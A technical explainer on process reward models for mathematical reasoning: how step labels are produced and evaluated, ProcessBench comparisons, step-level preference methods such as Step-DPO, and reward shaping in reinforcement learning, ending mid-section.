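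Rejection sampling is harder to trace because developers can use it while preparing data, without listing it as a training stage. DeepSeek describes the fine-tuning data for its V4 specialists as high-quality and domain-specific, and that data could well include filtered answers from earlier models.

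## How process reward models are built and tested

To build a process reward model (PRM) like those Meta used to filter Llama 3's mathematics data, a developer needs a large set of solutions, a rule for dividing them into steps, and a label for every step. Labeling is the hardest part, because researchers disagree about what the labels should mean and the cheap ways of producing them are inaccurate.

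### What a step label means

Most developers treat each paragraph of a solution as a step. But some models start a new paragraph for every line of algebra, while others put half a proof into one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the steps more even in size by asking a language model to move the paragraph breaks without changing the text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes alternatives, such as merging neighbouring steps or placing the breaks according to the model's confidence.

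A step label can be a judgment of whether the step is correct or an estimate of the prefix value, the probability that a given model continuing from that step reaches the right final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses "PRM" for a model of step correctness, but notes that some papers define a PRM as a model of the prefix value.

The two meanings come apart when a valid step leads to a dead end. Suppose that a model has to integrate x eˣ and writes

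∫ x eˣ dx = (x²/2) eˣ − ∫ (x²/2) eˣ dx

This step is correct, but it makes the integral harder. The prefix has a high value if the model usually starts again, and a low value if it usually continues and fails to reach the answer.

A wrong step can also have a high prefix value if the model tends to correct its mistakes. Suppose it writes 17 × 6 = 112, then checks the result by adding 60 and 42, and continues with 102. The first step is wrong, but its prefix value may be close to 1 if the model nearly always checks its arithmetic.

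The prefix value also depends on the problem's difficulty. A correct step in an Olympiad problem may have a value of 0.05, while a wrong step in an easy problem may have a value of 0.6. Some PRMs, such as BiRM, therefore have two outputs, one for correctness and one for the chance of eventual success.

### Human labels

The best-known human-labeled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues (2023) used to train a model that chooses among sampled solutions. It contains about 800,000 step labels on solutions that a language model wrote to problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators labeled each step 1 if it was correct and reasonable, −1 if it was not, and 0 if it was ambiguous. Ambiguous steps could include valid but unhelpful ones. When Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on this dataset, they counted 0 as correct.

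PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error in each solution because it is often debatable whether later steps are correct. If a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still lead to a wrong answer. The drawback is that the dataset contains almost no examples of a model recovering from a mistake.

Human labelling is expensive, and it is more difficult for harder problems. For the ProcessBench test set, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but they were still hesitant about competition problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed on the location of the first error. Even among the faulty solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators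 all agreed only 48% of the time.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces human annotators with a language model and an answer key. The model writes several continuations from the end of each step, and a program checks how many reach the known answer. The fraction that do is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix value.

If 2 of 8 continuations are right, the soft label is the proportion, 0.25. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so here it is 1. The soft label has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/8) ≈ 0.15, and a 95% confidence interval for the true prefix value runs from about 0.03 to 0.65. Halving the standard error would take 32 continuations per step.

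A step gets a hard label of 0 if all n continuations fail, which can happen even when the step could still lead to a correct answer. If each continuation from the prefix succeeds with probability V, the chance that all n fail is (1 − V)ⁿ.

| Prefix value | Chance of label 0, 8 continuations | Chance of label 0, 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.01% |
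| 0.50 | 0.4% | almost 0 |

These are the chances that a correct step gets a wrong label, and they accumulate over a solution. With eight correct steps, each with a prefix value of 0.25, the chance that at least one is labeled 0 is 57%. Sampling more continuations fixes this, but it also makes incorrect steps more likely to be labeled correct. If the model recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the faulty step is labeled correct 57% of the time with 8 continuations and 97% of the time with 32. Extra sampling gives a better estimate of the prefix value, but the prefix value doesn't measure whether a step is correct.

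A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' annotators found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports what Alibaba's Qwen team learned from labelling millions of solutions with 8 continuations per step. The PRM got worse as the team raised the number of successful continuations required for a positive label above one. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well on the raw data, but hard labels were clearly better after the team filtered out unreliable examples. The researchers attribute this to soft labels giving many correct steps scores well below 1, which blurs the difference between correct and incorrect steps.

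This method takes a lot of computing. At seven steps per solution, 3 million solutions would need 168 million continuations. OmegaPRM (Luo and colleagues, 2024) needs less because it uses a binary search to find the first error. It samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeed, it looks for the error in the second half; otherwise, it looks in the first half. A 16-step solution needs 4 checks instead of 16. The search can miss an early mistake that the model can repair, since continuations from later points will still succeed.

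### Labels from a judge, and consensus

A developer can instead use a strong language model to check each step. The model assesses correctness directly, without needing a reference answer, but its mathematical ability limits the accuracy of its labels.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 examples twice, once using continuations and once using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They kept only the examples for which both methods agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these found errors far better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The two methods make different kinds of mistakes, so their agreement is good evidence that a label is right. The filter probably also removes many hard problems, because the methods are more likely to disagree on them.

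*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists further combinations. ActPRM uses human annotators only for steps where the automatic signal is uncertain. FOVER takes its labels from formal verification tools such as Isabelle, which are accurate but work only on reasoning written in a formal language.

### Classifiers, written critiques and implicit rewards

The simplest PRM is a step classifier. It has the same structure as an ordinary reward model, but the developer reads off its output at the end of each step. A sigmoid turns it into a score r_t between 0 and 1. With labels y_t of 1 or 0, the loss for a solution is

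L = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

With soft labels, Zhang and colleagues used the squared error (r_t − y_t)² instead.

Suppose the first error is in step 3, so the labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the model's scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.357 = 0.685, which equals −log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). The product, 0.504, is the probability the model assigns to the first error being in step 3. Training a step classifier on labels that stop at the first error therefore amounts to training it to locate that error.

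A generative PRM writes a critique before it gives a score. Typically it ends the critique with "yes" or "no", and the step's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two words. Its training loss can combine two terms,

L = −log p(z∗|x, s₁…s_t) + λ × (classification loss for r_t)

where z∗ is a reference critique, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, and λ sets the weight of the second term. ThinkPRM (Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) learns from long critiques that another reasoning model wrote. GenPRM can also write code to check a step, and runs it before giving a score. Generative PRMs can spend more computation on difficult steps and explain their scores, but Liu and colleagues point out that they are slower and cost more to run than classifiers.

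An implicit PRM gets step scores from a model that has only seen outcome labels. Yuan and colleagues (2024) start with DPO's implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref), and train it to predict whether a complete answer is right. Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, this reward splits into one part for each step:

score of step t = β log(π(s_t|x, s₁…s_{t−1}) / π_ref(s_t|x, s₁…s_{t−1}))

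The parts are meaningful because of an identity that holds for any two language models. If we average π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's continuations of a prefix, we get the same ratio for the prefix alone. The scores up to step t therefore add up to

β log E[exp(r̂(y)/β)]

where the average runs over those continuations. This is a form of prefix value for the reference model, and each step's score is the change in it.

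Suppose that β = 1 and that r̂ is 1 point higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A step that raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 50% scores 0.26, and one that lowers it from 25% to zero scores −0.36. A correct but routine step that leaves the chance at 25% scores 0, and a valid step that leads to a dead end gets a negative score. An implicit PRM is therefore poorly suited to testing whether each step is correct, although its scores may suit reinforcement learning, where PRIME uses them.

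### PRMs that need few step labels or none

Implicit PRMs and sampled continuations still depend on known answers. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM, called uPRM, without answers or step labels. They placed a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a candidate error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measured how probable a language model found those signs. The score for a first error in step 3 is

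log p(+ after step 1) + log p(+ after step 2) + log p(− after step 3)

This has the same form as the classifier's log-probability but comes from a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers put several solutions with their candidate labels into one prompt, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to propose error positions with high joint scores.

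Scoring solutions together can produce a very high joint score when every solution has its error marked in the same position, wherever the real errors are, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction. The method also relies on the language model's existing knowledge of mathematics, because it brings out an ability to recognise errors that the model acquired in earlier training.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a small number of human labels with many outcome labels. Their model, RSP, allows for repairs. For each step it predicts a probability a_t that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability b_t that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability g_t that the reasoning is valid after step t is then

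g_t = g_{t−1}(1 − a_t) + (1 − g_{t−1}) b_t, with g₀ = 1

| Step | a_t | b_t | g_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the problem | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2. Makes a likely mistake | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3. Notices and corrects it | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The loss compares g_t with the step label where one exists. When only the final result is known, the loss compares the last g_t with that result, and the gradient passes back through the formula to earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one.

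### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that always reports "no error" scores zero.

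| Model | Source of labels, or method | Year | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | implicit, from outcomes | 2025 | 47.3 | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | sampled continuations | 2024 | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| uPRM | no labels | 2026 | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 2024 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| RSP | human and outcomes | 2026 | | | 65.8 |
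| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | consensus | 2025 | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | consensus | 2025 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompted as a judge | 2024 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | prompted as a judge | 2024 | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two 2026 methods trail the Qwen team's PRMs because they are designed to need fewer labels. uPRM averages 11 points more than its base model does when the base model evaluates each solution separately. RSP scores 58.3 with step labels alone, 56.2 with outcome labels alone and 65.8 with both. Outcome labels can therefore teach a model a good deal about individual steps.

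The best result in the table belongs to o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training as a PRM. OpenAI released it in 2024, and reasoning models have improved greatly since. For finding errors, a PRM's main advantage over a current reasoning model is probably its lower cost.

The PRMs in the table differ in their base models and data, so the table can't show which source of labels is best. Zhang and colleagues ran a closer comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels. They also used each PRM to choose the best of eight answers, which had been the usual way to test PRMs.

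| Labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at selecting answers. A best-of-8 test counts only final answers, so it penalises a PRM for rejecting a right answer reached through a faulty step. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2. When Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten PRMs in this way on three benchmarks, the averages all fell between 60.0 and 60.8, so such a test can hardly distinguish a good PRM from a bad one.

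Some PRMs seem to score solutions mainly by their final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they tested, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the last step of a solution more than 40% of the time. An outcome reward model that had never trained on step labels scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several PRMs.

The hardest cases in ProcessBench are the 521 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, because the answer gives no sign of the error. Averaged over the four sets, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%, and the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM found it in 58.1%.

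### Where PRMs fail

PRMs often do badly on problems unlike those they trained on. The Qwen team's classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels fell from an F1 of 62.5 on GSM8K to 7.7 on Omni-MATH. It accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the faulty ones. The PRM800K classifier did better on Omni-MATH, scoring 44.3, although its human labels were all for solutions to MATH problems. There is less training data outside mathematics, and Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially those that output only a number, are unreliable when the subject changes. VersaPRM tries to fix this by training on automatically labelled reasoning from several fields. Sampled continuations can't help label reasoning for tasks such as giving advice, which have no known answer to check against.

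Long reasoning causes a different problem, because recent models often backtrack after finding a mistake. PRM800K labels steps only up to the first error, so a PRM trained on it has little basis for recognising a successful correction. Gan and colleagues used several PRMs to choose among 8 to 128 answers to each MATH problem. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers, averaged over these sample sizes.

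| Model that wrote the answers | One answer, no selection | Step classifier (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 43.6 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 51.6 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 63.3 |

The step classifier helped with LLaMA's answers, but with the DeepSeek reasoning model's answers it did worse than no selection. The reasoning model's own score is suspiciously low for a model of its type, so a length limit may have cut off many of its answers. If so, the result partly reflects how well each PRM recognises unfinished answers.

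RSP's repair probability likely explains only part of its lead. Removing the repair probability lowered the average accuracy of selected answers by 0.8 points and the ProcessBench score by 1.3. ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the first error, so it isn't designed to detect what the repair probability adds. The loss from removing it was 3.3 points when the PRM guided a search by scoring unfinished solutions.

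PRMs can also become outdated as the models they score improve. The value of a prefix depends on which model continues it. If a weak model succeeds from some point 5% of the time and a newer one 80% of the time, labels based on the weak model's continuations will often mark a good step as an error. Human labels for correctness don't have this problem, but a PRM trained on them may still miss kinds of mistakes that its training solutions didn't contain. ProcessBench can't measure how often this happens with current models, because all its solutions come from Qwen and Llama models released by 2024.

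## Choosing answers and building preference pairs with step scores

A PRM scores each step of a solution, but best-of-N sampling needs one score for the whole solution, so a developer needs a rule for combining the step scores. Training can also use the step scores separately to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce and which to penalise.

### From step scores to a solution score

The table applies four common rules to three made-up solutions.

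| Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak step: 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Four steps at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Fifteen steps at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the solution with the weak step above the one with four steps at 0.7, although the weak step is probably wrong. In a longer solution, a single bad step would lower the mean even less. The minimum reflects the bad step regardless of the solution's length. The product ranks the fifteen-step solution last.

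The right rule depends on what the scores estimate. If the training labels stop at the first error, a score estimates the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. The product of these chances is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) use the product for this reason in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. If the scores are accurate, the fifteen-step solution should have a low product, because fifteen steps with a 10% risk each usually include an error. If the PRM gives 0.9 even to trivial steps, the product penalises solutions just for being long. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests. They tried the product and the minimum, counting ambiguous steps as either correct or wrong, and the four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of 500 problems, a range of four problems.

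Scores that estimate the prefix value already include the risk of later errors, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. The minimum can mislead too. On a hard problem, a correct solution might have prefix values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, and a wrong one 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Choosing by the minimum selects the wrong solution, while choosing by the last score selects the correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score chose significantly better answers than the product or the minimum with PRMs trained on sampled continuations, but worse ones with PRMs trained on human or judge labels. An implicit PRM scores changes in value, so the natural rule is to add its scores.

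Published comparisons don't always match the rule for combining step scores to the way the PRM's training labels were made. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, including one of the Math-Shepherd type, and the minimum for PRMs with other kinds of score. Math-Shepherd's labels come from continuations, so the last score might have suited that model better. But a PRM that works best with the last score functions as an outcome reward model, since its scores for earlier steps don't affect which answer is chosen.

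### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

The best-known evidence for PRMs comes from a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from a model based on GPT-4, then used each of three methods to choose one solution per problem. They repeated the test on 234 questions from recent American school examinations (AP) and mathematics competitions (AMC), with 100 solutions per question. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

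| Method | MATH, 1,860 solutions | AP and AMC, 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Majority vote | 69.6 | 61.3 |

On MATH, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model did slightly worse as that number rose, a sign of over-optimisation that the PRM didn't show. In all three AP subjects, the outcome model did worse than a simple vote, and its overall lead over voting came from the competition questions.

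Lightman and colleagues point out that this isn't a fair test of the two kinds of label, because the models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had over ten times as many, drawn at random. For the PRM, the researchers picked wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. They estimate that picking solutions this way gives the same benefit with 2.6 times fewer labels.

They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and every reward model was trained on the same solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large PRM, which marked a solution as right only if every step passed, came second, and labels from checking the final answer came third. Since the large PRM supplied both the step labels and the stricter outcome labels, the gap between their results must come from knowing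 where the error is. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had found no such gap in final accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of step labelling in that study.

### Stronger generators and written verdicts

Zheng and colleagues write in their survey of PRMs that choosing the best of N answers with a PRM consistently improves performance. This is broadly true compared with taking a single answer, but majority voting also improves on a single answer and needs no reward model. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM selection with majority voting on GSM8K, using 5 and 15 samples. The PRM often beat voting with two weaker 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but lost to it with two stronger ones. With the strongest model, voting among 15 answers raised accuracy from 89.3% to about 93%. The three PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained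 on different labels also scored slightly below voting among eight answers.

Voting succeeds whenever the right answer is the most common one, which is usually the case for a strong model. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring solution is right, so a single overrated mistake can make it fail. A PRM helps most when right answers are present but rare among the sampled solutions, as in the AMC questions, where choosing with the PRM solved 53.2% and voting solved 32.8%.

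A developer can combine voting with PRM scores by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the paper that introduced OmegaPRM, reports that this raised Gemini Pro's score on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%. Voting alone would have produced part of that gain. Lightman and colleagues found that weighting votes this way did not noticeably improve on using their PRM alone.

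Generative outcome verifiers are another alternative to PRMs. They read a complete solution, write a critique and give one verdict. According to Liu and colleagues, generative reward models usually choose better answers than classifiers built on the same language model, and PRMs often choose better than outcome models when step labels are reliable. Neither result shows how a step classifier compares with a generative verifier of whole answers. The comparison is also less clear-cut than Lightman and colleagues' was, because a verifier that critiques a solution line by line is judging the process, even if the developer keeps only the final verdict.

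### Filtering and cutting solutions before fine-tuning

The simplest way to use step scores in training is as an extra filter in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The developer keeps a solution only if its final answer is right and its steps score well enough, as Meta did for Llama 3's mathematics data.

How much this helps depends on the PRM. Suppose that 600 solutions have the right answer, of which 500 are sound and 100 are lucky guesses. A PRM that rejects 58% of the lucky guesses and 5% of the sound solutions lowers the share of guesses from 17% to 8%. The 58% is about the share of errors that the Qwen team's largest PRM located in ProcessBench's solutions with right answers. The classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located only about 4%. A PRM that rejects 4% of the lucky guesses and 5% of the sound solutions discards 25 sound solutions and leaves the share of guesses at 17%.

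Filtering can also keep the usable parts of failed solutions, which ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards. If a PRM finds the first error in step 4, the developer can fine-tune on steps 1 to 3, leaving out the end-of-answer marker so that the model doesn't learn to stop halfway. Or the model can write new continuations from step 3 until one succeeds, which yields a complete solution to train on.

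### Pairs that share a prefix

Step-DPO, which Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, introduced, compares two possible next steps from the same point. Let h stand for the problem and the correct steps so far, s_w for a correct next step and s_l for an incorrect one. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log(π(s_w|h)/π_ref(s_w|h)) − β log(π(s_l|h)/π_ref(s_l|h)))

This is the ordinary DPO loss with h as the prompt and a single step as the answer. Lai and colleagues build the pairs as follows:

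1. The model solves problems with known answers, labelling its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the researchers keep the solutions that fail.
2. A person or GPT-4 reads each failed solution up to the first error. That step becomes s_l.
3. The model writes several continuations from just before the error. The first step of one that reaches the right answer becomes s_w, and a further check can remove cases where this step is itself wrong.

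This produced about 10,000 pairs. The preferred steps come from the model itself because this worked better than using GPT-4's corrections. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that started at 54.8% on MATH reached 55.8% when trained with its own steps and 55.1% when trained with GPT-4's corrections.

*Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) instead starts from a correct solution, so no one needs to find errors. It cuts the solution at a chosen step, samples continuations until one ends in a wrong answer, and pairs the correct solution with the failed branch. Even with the ordinary whole-answer loss, the shared steps have no effect, because their log-probabilities are the same on both sides and cancel. The benefit of leaving good steps alone therefore comes from how the developer builds the pairs and doesn't require a special loss. Xu and colleagues similarly call Step-DPO more of a data construction method.

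Search over partial solutions produces many such pairs. A tree search extends a solution by several alternative steps, estimates the value of each and explores further from the promising ones. Any two branches from the same point can form a pair. OmegaPRM's search produced 1.5 million step labels this way. *CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error cover too few lines of reasoning. It also adds the estimated difference in value to the loss, so that a pair with values of 0.9 and 0.1 can count for more than one with values of 0.50 and 0.45. *TPO* (2024) ranks several branches at once instead of splitting the tree into pairs. When Xu and colleagues used search to answer questions, keeping the best-scoring steps as the solution grew was usually worse than voting or best-of-N over complete answers, perhaps because their PRM couldn't score early steps accurately.

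### What changes in the training target

Suppose a failed solution has six steps, with the first error in step 4. The table shows the initial weight each method puts on each step's log-probability, with β = 0.1.

| Method | Steps 1–3 (correct) | Step 4 (error) | Steps 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the cut solution | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO on whole answers | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
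| Step-DPO | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

Lai and colleagues argue that whole-answer DPO introduces noise by penalising correct steps along with the error. These penalties are noise because the same steps also occur in preferred answers. For example, if a good opening step appears in 60% of a model's solutions, and solutions are right 50% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it, then the step is in 88% of the right solutions and 45% of the wrong ones. If DPO pairs a random right solution with a random wrong one, then in 48% of pairs only the right solution contains the step, which raises the step's probability. In 5% of pairs only the wrong solution contains it, which lowers that probability. In the rest, the step is in both solutions and its effect cancels, or it is in neither. Step pairs give the same guidance with fewer examples, which helps most when solutions are long and pairs are few.

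With enough training, though, the two kinds of pair can lead to different policies. A step's advantage is its prefix value minus the average for steps the reference model would write there. *GPO* (2025) proves that if the labels follow this advantage, the optimal policy multiplies the step's probability by exp(advantage/β), up to rescaling. Whole-answer training with a reward of 1 for a right answer instead multiplies it by the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations. For a step with prefix value V, that average is 1 + V(e^(1/β) − 1).

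If two equally likely steps have prefix values of 0.8 and 0.4, and β = 0.1, whole-answer training makes the better step twice as likely as the other, while step training makes it 55 times as likely. Whole-answer training can leave the weaker step more probability because it also improves the steps that follow. The step objective scores each step by how well the old model would continue from it, so it can nearly eliminate a valid approach that the old model often failed to complete correctly. Correctness labels avoid this because two valid steps get the same label.

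### How much step pairs gain

Lai and colleagues compared DPO and Step-DPO using 5,000 pairs for each method. Xu and colleagues later tested both methods and their own, Full-Step-DPO, on four models. The table shows accuracy on MATH in per cent.

| Model | Tested by | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Lai and colleagues | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | |
| Qwen2-72B | Lai and colleagues | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | |
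| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Xu and colleagues | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Xu and colleagues | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Xu and colleagues | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Xu and colleagues | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

With the same number of pairs, Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on the small model and 1.6 on the large one. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of test problems alone, so the lead on the small model could be chance. The lead on the large model is more convincing, and Lai and colleagues saw the biggest improvements, up to 3 points with all 10,000 pairs, in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

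The much wider gaps in Xu and colleagues' results are weak evidence about step pairs, because their DPO run probably had bad settings or data. It took Qwen2-7B from 53.9% to 20.0%, whereas Lai and colleagues' run took the same fine-tuned model from 54.8% to 55.0%. Compared with the starting models, Step-DPO changed MATH accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.2 points. On two less familiar test sets, it lowered five of eight scores and raised two. However, the Mistral and Llama models learned from steps that another model had written, which Lai and colleagues had already found to work less well.

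Full-Step-DPO did better than Step-DPO on all four models. It trains on whole solutions but weights each step by its score. In a rejected solution, step i gets the weight exp(−γrᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms over all steps, so low-scoring steps get a larger penalty. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the lowest-scoring step gets at most 1.65 times the weight of the highest-scoring one, and correct steps still get most of the penalty they would get with equal weights. The weights also add up to 1, so a ten-step solution gets about a tenth of the total weight it would get in ordinary DPO, which could by itself make training more stable.

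The PRM that produced these weights was also trained without separately judged steps. Xu and colleagues labeled every step of a solution right or wrong according to its final answer. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome reward model the same way, applying the label to every token. Full-Step-DPO is therefore evidence that a finer use of outcome information can help, but not evidence that step labels help.

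Other studies also report modest gains. GPO's version of DPO, which concentrates on critical steps, beat ordinary DPO on seven benchmark scores by 1 to 7 points. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds step labels to KTO, which learns from unpaired answers marked good or bad. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 60.6% for KTO, a difference of 13 problems. After one round, it beat Step-DPO on MATH-500 (59.4% against 56.8%) but trailed it on the smaller AMC23 test (22.5% against 27.5%). *MDPO* (2025) combines pairs of whole solutions, continuations and single steps. It gained 2.3 points on MATH over the starting Qwen2 model, but this comparison doesn't show how much each kind of pair contributed.

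Lai and colleagues matched the number of pairs but not their content, so some of Step-DPO's lead may come from GPT-4's checking or from the extra sampling around each error. A stricter test would use the same failed solutions throughout and change only which of their steps the loss covers.

### The cost of steps and labels

Step pairs require solutions that divide cleanly into steps. Lai and colleagues got these by prompting for numbered steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which ran Step-DPO for comparison, used only its step-by-step solutions because they had the clearest boundaries. Reasoning written in long, wandering paragraphs has no such boundaries. If the steps are too large, the rejected step contains good work as well as the mistake, which is the same problem whole answers have, on a smaller scale.

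Errors in locating the mistake also matter more, because the whole penalty falls on one step. If the labelled step comes before the real mistake, the model learns to avoid a correct step. If it comes after, the mistake is already in the shared prefix, and the preferred step is one that happened to reach the right answer despite it. Replacing GPT-4 with a PRM makes labelling cheaper but introduces the PRM's own errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the search for errors by using a symbolic checker to build faulty reasoning in which the position of the first error is known. It uses this reasoning to train PRMs, and the method works only for reasoning that such a checker can handle.

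As with ordinary DPO, hard problems yield few pairs because few continuations reach the right answer. The two steps in a pair may also differ in little more than one number or sign. Such similar pairs are prone to likelihood displacement, so Step-DPO may need the same safeguards as ordinary DPO, such as an added likelihood term for the preferred step.

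## Step rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use step scores directly as rewards. Some step rewards leave the training objective unchanged and affect only how fast the model learns to reach right answers. Others change the objective, for example by rewarding the model for writing more steps. The effect depends on what the scores measure and how the algorithm combines them.

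Suppose a model starts a problem with a 50% chance of solving it. It writes four steps, and its chance of reaching the right answer is 60% after the first, 20% after the second, 20% after the third and zero after the fourth. If each step's reward is the change in this chance, the rewards are +0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.2. They add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.5). If the solution had ended in the right answer, the rewards would have added up to +0.5, whatever the chances after the earlier steps.

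### Rewards that keep the same optimum

Let V_t be the prefix value after step t, and let r be 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over a solution of T steps, the intermediate values cancel:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (r − V_{T−1}) = r − V₀

V₀ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can't affect which policy is best. Maximising the total of these step rewards is therefore the same as maximising the chance of a right answer.

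This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer chooses any function Φ of the current state (here, the partial solution) and adds Φ(after) − Φ(before) to the reward for each step. If every finished solution has the same Φ, the additions sum to a constant for each prompt and the optimal policy stays the same. In the example, Φ is the prefix value for unfinished solutions and 0 for finished ones, and the last step also receives the outcome reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any step bonus without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment. They mention an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in small circles because it earned rewards for moving towards its destination but lost nothing for moving away.

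Φ doesn't have to be accurate. If a faulty estimate puts the value after step 2 at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the rewards become +0.1, +0.3, −0.7 and −0.2, which still add up to −0.5. The error moves blame from step 2 to step 3, which can slow learning, but the total still depends only on the outcome.

### Adding later rewards or using one step's reward

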